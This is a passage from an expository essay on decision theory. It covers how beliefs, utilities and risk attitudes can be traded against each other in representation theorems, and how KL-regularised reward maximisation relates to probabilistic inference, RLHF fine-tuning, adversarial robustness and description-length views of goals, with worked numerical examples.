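represents the same preferences, provided that $bu + a$ stays positive and the probabilities change to match. With $k = 1$ and $l = 0$ this is the exchange above.

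Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why Jeffrey's theory determines an agent's beliefs and values less fully than its rivals do. Other theories require the agent to rank gambles that may be causally impossible, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities they actually have for the agent. The agent therefore needs fewer preferences, which leaves fewer from which to work out the agent's beliefs and values.

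In a related observation published online in 2009, Vladimir Nesov wrote the expected utility of an event as a ratio $Q/P$, where $P$ is the event's probability and $Q$ is that probability times its expected utility. If all utilities are positive, $Q$ can be scaled to obey the laws of probability too, so the preferences alone don't establish that $P$, rather than $Q$, represents the agent's beliefs. Scott Garrabrant then found a geometric version, which Abram Demski described in 2018. Each event becomes an arrow that extends $P$ to the right and $Q$ upwards. The arrow for "one or the other" of two mutually exclusive events is the sum of their arrows, and the agent prefers events with steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle keeps them in order of steepness, as long as none passes the vertical, but it changes how far each one extends to the right, which represents probability.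 Demski called this a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork may be in either of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller also assigns a probability of one half to taking each path, though this number doesn't affect the decision. Turning the arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives these values.

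| Path and world | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, the left path is worth 0.25 on average and the right path −0.25. After the rotation, they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller's choice is now evidence about the world, because the probability of Left World is 25% if the traveller goes left and 69% if the traveller goes right. Going left is therefore evidence that left is the wrong way. It is still the better choice because the gap between the paths in Left World has doubled, from 2 to 4.

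Demski admitted having no good intuitive account of what such a traveller would be thinking, but accepted the result because it follows from Jeffrey's axioms. A theory can rule out this result by requiring that the probabilities of the worlds do not depend on the action, which Demski considered cheating. The requirement is reasonable if the traveller knows that choosing a path reveals nothing about the world. But an observer who sees only which path the traveller takes has to assume that the traveller believes this.

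The rotation is limited because the function $g$ must stay positive, and any sloping line falls below zero somewhere. If utilities are unbounded in both directions, the line must be flat, so the probabilities are unique and the utilities are fixed up to scale and zero point. This need not hold if utilities are unbounded in only one direction. With utilities running from 0 upwards without limit, $g(u) = 1 + u$ is always positive, and the new utilities, $u/(1+u)$, all lie below 1. As Broome notes, a utility function with no upper bound therefore need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. Unbounded utility in both directions is a strong assumption, and *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions another way to make the probabilities unique, which is to use the agent's direct judgements of which events are more probable as well as the agent's preferences.

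### Utilities that depend on the state

The statistician Leonard Savage separated probability from utility differently in 1954. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act, which excludes the traveller's strange correlation. An agent whose preferences over all such acts satisfy Savage's axioms maximises expected utility for some probability distribution, but that distribution is unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state.

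Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between a ticket that pays \$100 if the river floods and one that pays \$100 if it does not. If \$100 is worth the same to the homeowner either way, they must think the probability of a flood is 50%. But they might instead think the probability is 20% and that money is worth four times as much after a flood, when they would have a house to repair. The two tickets would still be equally good, because $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8 \times 1$.

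Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general rule. If we multiply the probability of each state $s$ by any positive, bounded number $\gamma(s)$, rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and divide every utility in that state by $\gamma(s)$, then the expected utility of every act changes by the same constant factor, so no choice changes. Unlike in Jeffrey's theory, the multipliers don't have to be a linear function of utility, and the new probabilities may be very different from the old ones.

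Savage's axioms exclude some of these cases. An agent violates them if it prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain but sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun, because its ranking of consequences depends on the state. The homeowner doesn't violate them, since more money is better in both states. An observer can get 50% rather than 20% only by also assuming that money has the same utility in both states. Karni calls this assumption a convention and argues that no choice among Savage's acts could refute it.

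Karni's remedy is to observe more kinds of choice. In one example, a patient receives a cholesterol test result (the signal), chooses a regimen of diet and exercise that affects the chance of a heart attack, and buys insurance, which is a bet on whether one happens. Some bets would exactly compensate the patient for the harm, and with such a bet in place, news about the risk does not change how the patient compares regimens. Karni uses this pattern to identify bets of constant utility, and from them a unique prior. The method assumes, among other things, that the patient's relative strength of preference between sums of money, for a given state of health, does not depend on the signal or the regimen. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices can often identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities when the agent departs from expected utility, as people may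 when they don't know the odds. Beliefs and utilities can therefore be exchanged partly because the expected utility formula multiplies probability by utility.

Finance makes deliberate use of the same freedom. Suppose a slump has a probability of 25%, and a dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a slump as at other times. Ignoring interest, they will pay

$$\frac{0.25 \times 2}{0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 1} = 0.40$$

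dollars for a contract that pays \$1 in a slump. A trader can price the contract as if the probability were 40% and investors didn't mind risk. These "risk-neutral probabilities" make the arithmetic easier, and traders know that they are not forecasts. Anyone who took them for investors' real beliefs would conclude that investors expect slumps far more often than they do.

### Beliefs that are not probabilities

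The exchanges so far replace one set of probabilities with another. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda, 2000) points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the decision rule changes too. Suppose an agent's degree of belief in an event with probability $p$ is $c = 9p + 1$. An event with a 60% chance gets 6.4 and its opposite gets 4.6. These sum to 11, although the agent's degree of belief in a certainty is only 10. Now suppose the agent values an option by adding up $cu - u$ over its possible outcomes. The earlier gamble scores $6.4 - 1 = 5.4$ and the sure 0.5 scores $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$. Both scores are nine times the ordinary expected utilities, so the agent makes the same choice.

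The philosopher Alan Hájek replied that $9p + 1$ is not a probability function, so an agent with those degrees of belief does not obey the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* answers that beliefs are not numbers, and that one state of mind can have several numerical representations. Similarly, people usually add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but they could record each length $x$ as $10^x$ and multiply. Beliefs recorded as $10^p$ would work just as well with a suitable decision rule. For example, 60% and 40% become about 3.98 and 2.51, and their product is 10, the number that represents 100%.

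But not every rewriting that preserves choices is a change of notation. An agent that is 70% confident of winning but, out of caution, treats this as a 60% chance will choose like one that is 60% confident and not cautious, but the first has an attitude to risk that the second lacks. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test. Each belief and each utility in the new description should depend only on its counterpart in the old one, and it should still be possible to combine any beliefs with any utilities. Zynda's example passes. The homeowner's state-dependent utilities fail, because the new utility of \$100 depends on the probability of a flood as well as on the old utility of \$100. By the same reasoning, the Jeffrey–Bolker exchange fails because $p'$ depends on $u$, so it gives the agent a different psychology that produces the same choices.

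### Attitudes to risk

Attitude to risk is a third possible explanation of an agent's behaviour, alongside beliefs and values. Rosas and colleagues divide an objective into the probabilities of possible histories, the return from each history, and a rule for turning the distribution of returns into one score, usually the expected value. They derive three exchanges from this division, each of which holds one ingredient fixed and trades the other two against each other. Each exchange was already known in some field, and the paper's contribution is to derive all three from one construction.

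The trade between probabilities and returns, called object duality, includes the Jeffrey–Bolker exchange and writing utilities as logarithms of probabilities. Its simplest form swaps the two completely. Expected return is a sum of products, so if all returns are non-negative, one can scale them to sum to 1, call them probabilities, and treat the old probabilities as returns.

Assessment duality trades returns against the rule for averaging them. A gambler who chooses a sure \$36 over an even chance of \$100 or nothing may care about the square root of money, which makes the sure sum worth 6 and the gamble 5. Or the gambler may value money at face value and use a cautious rule for averaging: take the average of the square roots and then square it. The gamble then scores 25 and the sure sum 36. Because squaring keeps positive numbers in order, the two descriptions agree on every gamble over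 money. They can disagree once something besides money is at stake. A gambler for whom the second \$100 is worth less than the first will do less work to earn it, even when there is no risk, but one who is only cautious about gambles will not. (KL penalties come from a version of this exchange that applies to the agent's choice of actions.)

The remaining exchange, representation duality, replaces an unusual averaging rule with an ordinary average under altered probabilities. A common rule for avoiding disasters is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes, up to some fraction of the total probability. Suppose the delivery robot's route scores 1 in ice, 4 in fog, 6 in rain, 11 in sun and 8 in extreme heat, all equally likely. The ordinary average is 6, but the average of the worst 40% is 2.5, so a robot using CVaR will prefer another route that always scores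 5. A robot using ordinary averages would make the same choice if it believed that the first route would have either ice or fog, with equal probability.

This pessimistic belief depends on the goal. If the operators switch from scoring speed to scoring battery health, ice and fog may become harmless, and sun and extreme heat may become the worst conditions. The robot that uses CVaR will then concentrate on sun and heat, while a robot that really believed in constant ice and fog would ignore them. Rosas and colleagues make the general point that altering the probabilities in this way requires already knowing the returns.

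A change of goal also makes the two agents in the earlier gamble behave differently. One expected to win 60% of the time and the other 75%. Suppose their goal changes so that losing has utility 1, winning 0 and the sure option 0.3, while their beliefs stay the same. The first agent now takes the gamble because it expects to lose 40% of the time, while the second expects to lose only 25% of the time and declines.

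### Whether evidence fixes the beliefs first

One could reply that an observer can determine an agent's beliefs first, because beliefs depend on evidence and values do not, and then infer the agent's values from its choices. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, for instance, derived the laws of probability from consistency conditions on beliefs before introducing utility. If an agent's beliefs follow the evidence, one might expect new evidence to expose the exchanged beliefs.

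Learning by Bayes' rule does not reveal the difference between the two agents. With $g(u) = 1 + u$, the exchange doubles the odds of winning from 3:2 to 3:1. Suppose both agents receive a tip that is three times as likely if the gamble will win as if it will lose. Bayes' rule triples their odds, so the first agent's become 9:2 (82%) and the second's become 9:1 (90%). The second agent's odds are still exactly double the first's, and the two still make the same choice between the gamble and any sure alternative. This holds for any sequence of evidence, because each update multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor.

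The agents stop agreeing if they adopt a probability directly. Suppose both accept a trusted report that such gambles win 55% of the time. The first values the gamble at 0.55 and prefers it to the sure 0.5. The second values it at $0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.275$ and prefers the sure option, which it values at 0.33. An observer who attributes the wrong beliefs to an agent may therefore predict its choices perfectly before such a report but badly after it. Karni cites the case of an insurer who represents a client's choices correctly but has the wrong prior. The insurer can misjudge the client's preferences after new information, and offer a policy that the client accepts but that gives the wrong incentives.

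Observed frequencies can rule out the second description only if the observer already knows that the agent is not a wishful thinker, and some people are wishful thinkers. In Bolker's theorem, as Broome notes, an event that is neither good nor bad news for the agent keeps its probability under every permitted exchange, so testing forecasts of such events cannot tell the two agents apart. Both could watch 1,000 practice rounds of the gamble, see 600 wins, and put the chance of winning a practice round at 60%. The second would still expect to win 75% of the time once a prize was at stake. If 1,000 agents of each kind then played once for a prize, about 600 of each would win, and the second kind would turn out to be wishful thinkers.

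Frequencies are more informative when one agent plays many times and cares about its total winnings. Since the agent may give up a little in one round to gain more in another, the exchange has to apply to the total. Let each of 1,000 independent rounds have a known 60% chance of winning, and let utility be the number of wins. The exchange multiplies the probability of each possible total $k$ by $a + bk$, which changes the expected number of wins by

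$$\frac{b \times \mathrm{variance}}{a + b \times 600}.$$

The variance is $1000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 240$. For any $a$ and $b$ that keep $a + bk$ positive for every total $k$ from 0 to 1,000, the expected number stays between 599.4 and 600.4. Small independent stakes thus allow almost no exchange. The most exchange is possible when nearly everything the agent cares about depends on a single uncertain event, for which there may be no frequencies to consult.

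## Reward maximisation as probabilistic inference

Exchanging beliefs for values still leaves an agent with both. A more drastic reinterpretation turns the reward itself into a probability. An agent that maximises reward, minus a penalty for departing from its usual behaviour, can then be described as trying to match a target distribution over actions. It can also be described as inferring which actions it probably took, given that the outcome was good. This approach is called planning as inference.

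### From a penalty to a target

Suppose the delivery robot left the factory with a habit of taking its three routes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This habit is its reference policy, $\pi_0$. Its operators reward the routes 0, 1 and 2, and train it on the KL-regularised objective,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Any reward $r(a)$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r(a)/\beta)$, so both sums fit under one logarithm:

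$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)}.$$

The terms $\pi_0(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)$ are positive but need not sum to 1. Let $Z$ be their sum. Dividing by it gives the target distribution,

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)}{Z}.$$

Now replace the denominator inside the logarithm with $Z\pi^*(a)$ and take out $\log Z$, which counts exactly once because the probabilities in $\pi$ sum to 1:

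$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the last term, so maximising the penalised reward and minimising the divergence from the target are the same task.

With $\beta = 1$, the robot's three terms are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. They sum to 2.79, so the target is 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the highest possible score is $\log 2.79 = 1.03$.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Score $J$ | KL from target |
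|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the habit | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Always take the third route | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Match the target | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 |

In every row, the score and the divergence from the target add up to 1.03. This holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so the two descriptions rank policies in the same order. If the third route closes, both predict that the robot will split its trips 38% to 62% between the other two.

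The two objectives produce different behaviour if someone stores the target distribution and then one of its inputs changes. If roadworks cut the third route's reward to 0, the reward maximiser changes its route probabilities from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, while a robot built to match the original probabilities keeps using them.

The habit can also be included in the reward. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, assumes a uniform reference policy and notes that this loses no generality, because any other reference policy can be absorbed into the reward. The new reward is $r(a) + \beta\log\pi_0(a)$, which for the robot comes to −0.69, −0.20 and 0.39. The exponentials of these numbers are again 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, so a robot with no habit and these rewards also takes the routes with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. But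 its reward for the third route is only 1.08 higher than for the first, compared with 2 for the robot with the habit.

The two robots behave differently once $\beta$ is halved. The probabilities become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80 for the robot with the habit, and 0.08, 0.21 and 0.70 for the robot without one. The smaller penalty gives more weight to the first robot's rewards but leaves the weight of its habit unchanged. In the second robot, the whole reward gets more weight, including the part that came from the habit. Recalculating the absorbed term with the new $\beta$ restores the agreement, but this requires knowing which part of the reward was once a habit, and the trips are not enough to determine that.

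### Sequences of actions

The same algebra applies to whole sequences if the control cost is a KL divergence. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) studies a class of problems that Emanuel Todorov introduced, in which a system moves with known probabilities $q$ without control. A controller can change these probabilities to $p$. The total cost is the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$, plus a cost for each state the system visits. The best $p$ is then $q$ times the exponential of minus the total state cost, divided by the sum $Z$ of these terms, and the lowest achievable cost is $-\log Z$.

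A drifting boat hits rocks nine times in ten, at a cost of 3, and otherwise reaches its dock at no cost. Weighting each outcome's probability by $e^{-\text{cost}}$ gives $0.9\,e^{-3} = 0.045$ for the rocks and 0.1 for the dock, so the best controller docks the boat 69% of the time. Its total cost is 1.93, compared with 2.70 for letting the boat drift and 2.30 for forcing it into the dock every time.

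In another example from Kappen and colleagues, the task is to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four places. The solution gives the first block an equal chance of going left or right. The most probable plan spreads the blocks out, one to each place, and then rebuilds the tower.

These problems are a restricted class. The controller must be able to change the transition probabilities in any way, except by making physically impossible moves possible, and the penalty for changing them must be a KL divergence. In the continuous version, this means that steering is penalised heavily in directions where the system has little noise. An engine control problem that penalises fuel use falls outside the class if fuel use follows some other rule.

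In most problems, the agent chooses actions and the environment determines what follows. Sergey Levine handles these by adding a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ at each step, which records whether the step was "optimal", with

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t)).$$

This is a probability only if no reward is above zero, but in a task of fixed length one can first subtract the largest reward from all of them. The robot's rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of success are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Out of 1,000 imaginary trips made from habit, 500 take the first route, 300 the second and 200 the third. About 68, 110 and 200 of these succeed. Among the successes, the three routes have shares of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. These match the target, so applying Bayes' rule with the habit as the prior gives the same result as optimising the KL-regularised objective.

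For a sequence of actions in an environment without chance, the probability given success at every step is proportional to the sequence's probability under the reference policy times the exponential of its total reward. To turn this into a policy, the agent works backwards. At the last step it faces a single choice, and the best score it can get from state $s$ is $\beta\log Z$ for that state, written $V(s)$. One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and then leads to a state with a known $V$. Treating the sum of the two as the action's reward and applying the same result gives

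$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta),$$

and a policy of $\pi_0(a\mid s)\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta)$. This is the soft Bellman equation, which Rosas and colleagues trace to Brian Ziebart's work of 2010. The value $V$ lies between the average of the $Q$ values and their maximum, and approaches the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks.

Suppose the robot chooses between a road worth 1.6 and a junction with two exits, worth 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, the junction is worth $\log(0.5 + 0.5\times 7.39) = 1.43$, because the robot sometimes takes the worse exit and incurs a penalty for avoiding it. It therefore takes the road 54% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational robot, which assumes its later choices will be optimal, values the junction at 2 and takes the road only 40% of the time.

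An entropy bonus and a KL penalty relative to a uniform policy differ by a constant that depends on the number of actions. In a sequence of decisions, that number can vary from state to state, and the two objectives can then lead to different behaviour. Suppose all rewards are zero, and the robot can drive to a square with ten roads out of it or into a lane with one. Under an entropy bonus with $\beta = 1$, the square has a value of $\log 10 = 2.30$ because the robot can choose among ten roads there, while the lane has a value of 0, so the robot goes to the square with probability 10/11. Under a KL penalty, both have a value of 0, so the robot goes to each half the time.

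### When success depends on luck

Conditioning on success can favour the worse option when the environment involves chance. Suppose an agent can choose between an even gamble on 0 or 2 and a sure 1.2. The gamble is worth 1 on average, so the sure option is better. If we subtract 2 from every reward and let an outcome with reward $r$ succeed with probability $e^r$, the gamble succeeds with probability $0.5e^{-2} + 0.5e^{0} = 0.57$ and the sure option with probability $e^{-0.8} = 0.45$. An agent that starts with no preference between the two and conditions on success therefore takes the gamble 56% of the time.

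Bayes' rule causes a problem here because it revises beliefs about the environment as well as the agent's own actions. Among the gambles that succeeded, 88% yielded 2. Sergey Levine describes the result as an agent that assumes it can influence its luck, subject to a penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence of the imagined odds from the real ones. In this example, the imagined winnings average 1.76 and the penalty is 0.33, so the gamble is worth 1.43. By the same formula, a 1% chance of gaining 10 with a 99% chance of losing 100 is worth 5.39, more than a guaranteed 5.

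The same calculation is correct in the boat example, because the controller actually changes the odds and doing so has a real cost.

The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. The gamble is then worth 1, and the agent takes the sure option 55% of the time. Levine shows that this is a case of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a limited family. Here, the family consists of the distributions over histories that the agent can bring about. For these, the score is still a constant minus the divergence from the target, so the ranking of policies is preserved, but the divergence can no longer reach zero. In the gamble example, even the best policy has a divergence of 0.22. Exact conditioning does not achieve even equivalence in one environment, because its policy does not maximise the KL-regularised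 objective.

Rosas and colleagues write both treatments as one formula with two settings. One controls how the agent averages over its own actions, and the other controls how it averages over the environment's responses. Conditioning on success uses the same positive value for both. The soft Bellman equation keeps that value for actions but uses zero for the environment, which gives an ordinary average over its responses. A negative value for the environment makes the agent cautious. With environment settings of 1, 0 and −1, the even gamble on 0 or 2 is worth 1.43, 1 and 0.57 respectively. The optimism is therefore an attitude to risk that comes with the inference model, without anyone having chosen it.

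The word "optimal" can also mislead. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the probabilities computed in this way do not represent the agent's real uncertainty about which action is best. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, another either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and all the others give slightly less than 1. The agent considers the two possibilities for the uncertain action equally likely. Over many rounds, it should try that action once, because doing so loses at most 3 in reward compared with the best choice and shows which reward the action gives.

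An agent that plans by inference uses the uncertain action's average reward, which is 0. With 101 actions and $\beta = 1$, it tries that action about 0.4% of the time, even though the action has a 50% chance of being the best. Thompson sampling, an older method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best, tries it in half of all first rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that planning as inference has produced good algorithms for problems where exploration is not the main difficulty. Their objection applies to the claim that the resulting distribution expresses what the agent knows, not to the derivation, which assumes that the rewards are known.

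### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Developers use the KL-regularised objective to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts and a reward model learns to predict which text they prefer. A pretrained language model then learns to produce texts that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging from its original distribution.

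In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the KL penalty stops the model from putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They consider this role more basic than the usual explanation, that the penalty keeps the model close to a sensible starting point. Without the penalty, this collapse would be optimal even with unlimited exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the average reward of a mixture of texts can't exceed the reward of the best text in it. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which training for reward made models less fluent and less varied.

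With the penalty, the best policy is the pretrained model's distribution times $\exp(r/\beta)$, normalised. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. This interpretation is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a model gives three possible replies with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a judge would find them inoffensive with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99. If the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability and $\beta = 1$, the best policy is the distribution of replies given that the judge finds the reply inoffensive, which is 0.68, 0.19 and 0.13. A model that maximised reward alone would always give the third reply, even though the judge is only nine percentage points more likely to find it inoffensive than the first.

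The analogy fits slightly less well for other values of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula squares the judge's probabilities, as if two independent judges had each approved the reply. With $\beta = 0.01$, it is as if a hundred had, and the third reply gets more than 99.9% of the probability. Korbak and colleagues correctly note that the reward can absorb $\beta$, but a developer who shrinks $\beta$ to get higher scores is counting the same evidence many times. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution collapses onto one output.

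They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning leads to collapse when it has no divergence to minimise, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to those of the KL-regularised objective. They conclude that the usual method succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that describing it as reward maximisation is correct but does not explain its success.

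The algebra alone does not establish this conclusion, because it equally allows matching the target to be redescribed as maximising a penalised reward. The success of another method does not show which description explains this one either. A better argument is that the penalised reward is an unusual reward. For a single text $x$, it is $r(x) + \beta\log\pi_0(x) - \beta\log\pi(x)$, which depends on how likely the model already is to produce $x$. The reward for $x$ therefore falls as the model becomes more likely to produce it, whereas an ordinary reward function would give $x$ the same score every time.

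Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes fine-tuning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general. The extra generality lies in how developers specify the target and which divergence they minimise, and these choices matter when a model cannot match the target exactly. Distribution matching does not make more policies attainable, because any target that gives nonzero probability to exactly the texts the pretrained model might produce is the optimum for some reward. That reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the pretrained model's.

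The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. One method is fine-tuning, and another is to sample replies from the unchanged model and keep each with a probability equal to the judge's chance of approving it. In the example, this keeps 79% of the replies, and those kept follow the target distribution exactly. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply a more efficient version to language model agents whose weights they cannot access. They run several copies of the agent in parallel, use a separately trained network to estimate how well each attempt will end, and periodically drop weak attempts and duplicate promising ones.

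In tests on online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, this method beat prompting-only methods. With enough computation at the time of use, it also beat reinforcement learning that updates a model's weights. With perfect estimates and unlimited copies, it would sample exactly from the target distribution. In practice, one can keep the attempt with the highest reward, as Hwang and colleagues suggest, but this favours reward more than a fair draw from the target distribution would.

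A steered model and a fine-tuned one could in principle have identical policies but different mechanisms. Removing the network that scores the attempts immediately returns the steered model to its original behaviour, while the fine-tuned model has no such part to remove. The identity also concerns only how policies score and does not describe how training moves between them. Korbak and colleagues mention a finding that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which the Bayesian account does not yet explain.

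### The penalty as an adversary

One can also read the penalty as protection against a reward that may be wrong. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that a regularised objective has the same optimal value as a game against an adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary picks a new reward, paying a price for departing from the original. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out what a KL penalty lets the adversary do. If it subtracts $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each action, where a negative $\Delta(a)$ is an increase, it must satisfy

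$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\exp(\Delta(a)/\beta) \le 1.$$

The worst permitted change for a policy $\pi$ is $\Delta(a) = \beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$, which makes the agent lose $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ on average, exactly the penalty. The terms in the constraint sum to at most 1, so they behave like a probability distribution. For any permitted change, the average loss equals the penalty minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from that distribution. This divergence is never negative, so the loss cannot exceed the penalty.

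When the robot uses its best policy, the adversary lowers the third route's reward by 0.97 and raises the others by 1.03 and 0.03. All three routes are then worth 1.03, so the robot gains nothing by changing how often it takes each. If the robot always takes the third route, the adversary can lower that route's reward by 1.61, to 0.39.

Each policy's worst case equals its score on the KL-regularised objective, so the game also reaches equivalence of ranking. But the adversary's reward changes with the policy, and no fixed reward can replace it. Husain and colleagues find it striking that the regularised policy is always optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. For the robot, that reward is 1.03 for every route, so every policy is optimal for it. The original objective has only one optimal policy, so the worst-case reward, used as an ordinary objective, does not reach even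 equivalence in one environment.

The protection is also limited because the constraint prevents the adversary from lowering one reward without raising another. The adversary may lower the third route's reward by 1 if it raises the other two by 0.56, and the robot then averages 1.09, above its guaranteed 1.03. If the third route's reward falls by 1 and nothing else changes, the robot averages only 0.82. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reward function that overstates the reward for one action and is correct for the rest, which is a plausible kind of error.

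Brekelmans and colleagues show the same trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent gets 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is in the square beside the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. A heavier penalty makes the agent robust to larger changes but lowers its guaranteed score.

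Objectives that produce the same policy can also imply different adversaries. With an even reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the robot behaves the same whether its objective has a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Under the KL penalty, the adversary lowers the third route's reward by 0.69 and raises the others, so that every route is worth 1.31. Under the entropy bonus, it raises all three rewards until every route is worth 2.41, and a guarantee against reward increases is of little use. The two objectives differ by a constant that doesn't affect the robot's choices but does affect what the policy is supposed to be robust to. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, an earlier analysis based on entropy reached the odd conclusion that more regularisation could make an agent less robust. Measuring divergence from a reference policy avoids that conclusion.

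Even the KL penalty is consistent with more than one set of permitted changes to the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) works in the opposite direction, deriving the penalty from a set of possible rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues report that its set for the KL penalty is smaller than theirs and has a different shape, though the worst case leads to the same objective. A designer worried about a particular error in the reward would therefore do better to list the possible errors first and derive the penalty from them.

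## Preferences written as predictions: description length and free energy

Planning as inference turns a reward into a target distribution over an agent's actions. A goal can also take the form of a prediction about the world, which the agent then acts to make true. John Wentworth reached this idea through coding theory in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a version of it to explain both perception and action. If preferences are predictions, a mind might not need desires separate from its beliefs.

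### Goals as codes

An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things. Morse code, for example, has a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model gives outcome $x$ the probability $P(x)$, the best code for that model gives $x$ a description of length $-\log P(x)$. Wentworth chooses the model to fit the goal, rather than to fit the facts as is usual. Under a model in which houses are likely and piles of lumber are not, a builder who turns lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

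To convert a utility function $u$ into such a model, set

$$P(x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha u(x))}{Z}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad -\log P(x) = \log Z - \alpha u(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average code length is a constant minus $\alpha$ times the expected utility, so the two objectives put all policies in the same order. The conversion also works in reverse, with $\log P(x)$ as the utility.

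Let the outcome be the delivery robot's route, with $\alpha = 1$. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 give the model probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and code lengths of 2.41, 1.41 and 0.41 (in natural-log units, each worth 1.44 bits). For any policy $\pi$, the average code length splits into the policy's entropy and its KL divergence from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log P(x)] = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P).$$

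| Policy | Expected utility | Code length | Entropy | KL from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the third route | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Mix as the model does | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Choose evenly | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.31 |

Always taking the third route gives the shortest code, but mixing the routes gives the smallest divergence. The divergence is code length minus entropy, so an agent that minimises only the divergence is maximising utility with an entropy bonus. Making the world match the model is therefore the objective of a soft-optimal agent, whereas an agent that minimises code length alone is an ordinary utility maximiser.

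The value of $\alpha$ matters only to the agent that matches the model. A utility function does not determine $\alpha$, so it does not determine which distribution the world should resemble.

Wentworth proposes to remove the difference between the two agents by describing more of the world. Suppose an agent can let either a coin flip or a die roll settle some outcome. If both happen anyway, and the description includes both results, the total entropy is the same whichever one the agent uses.

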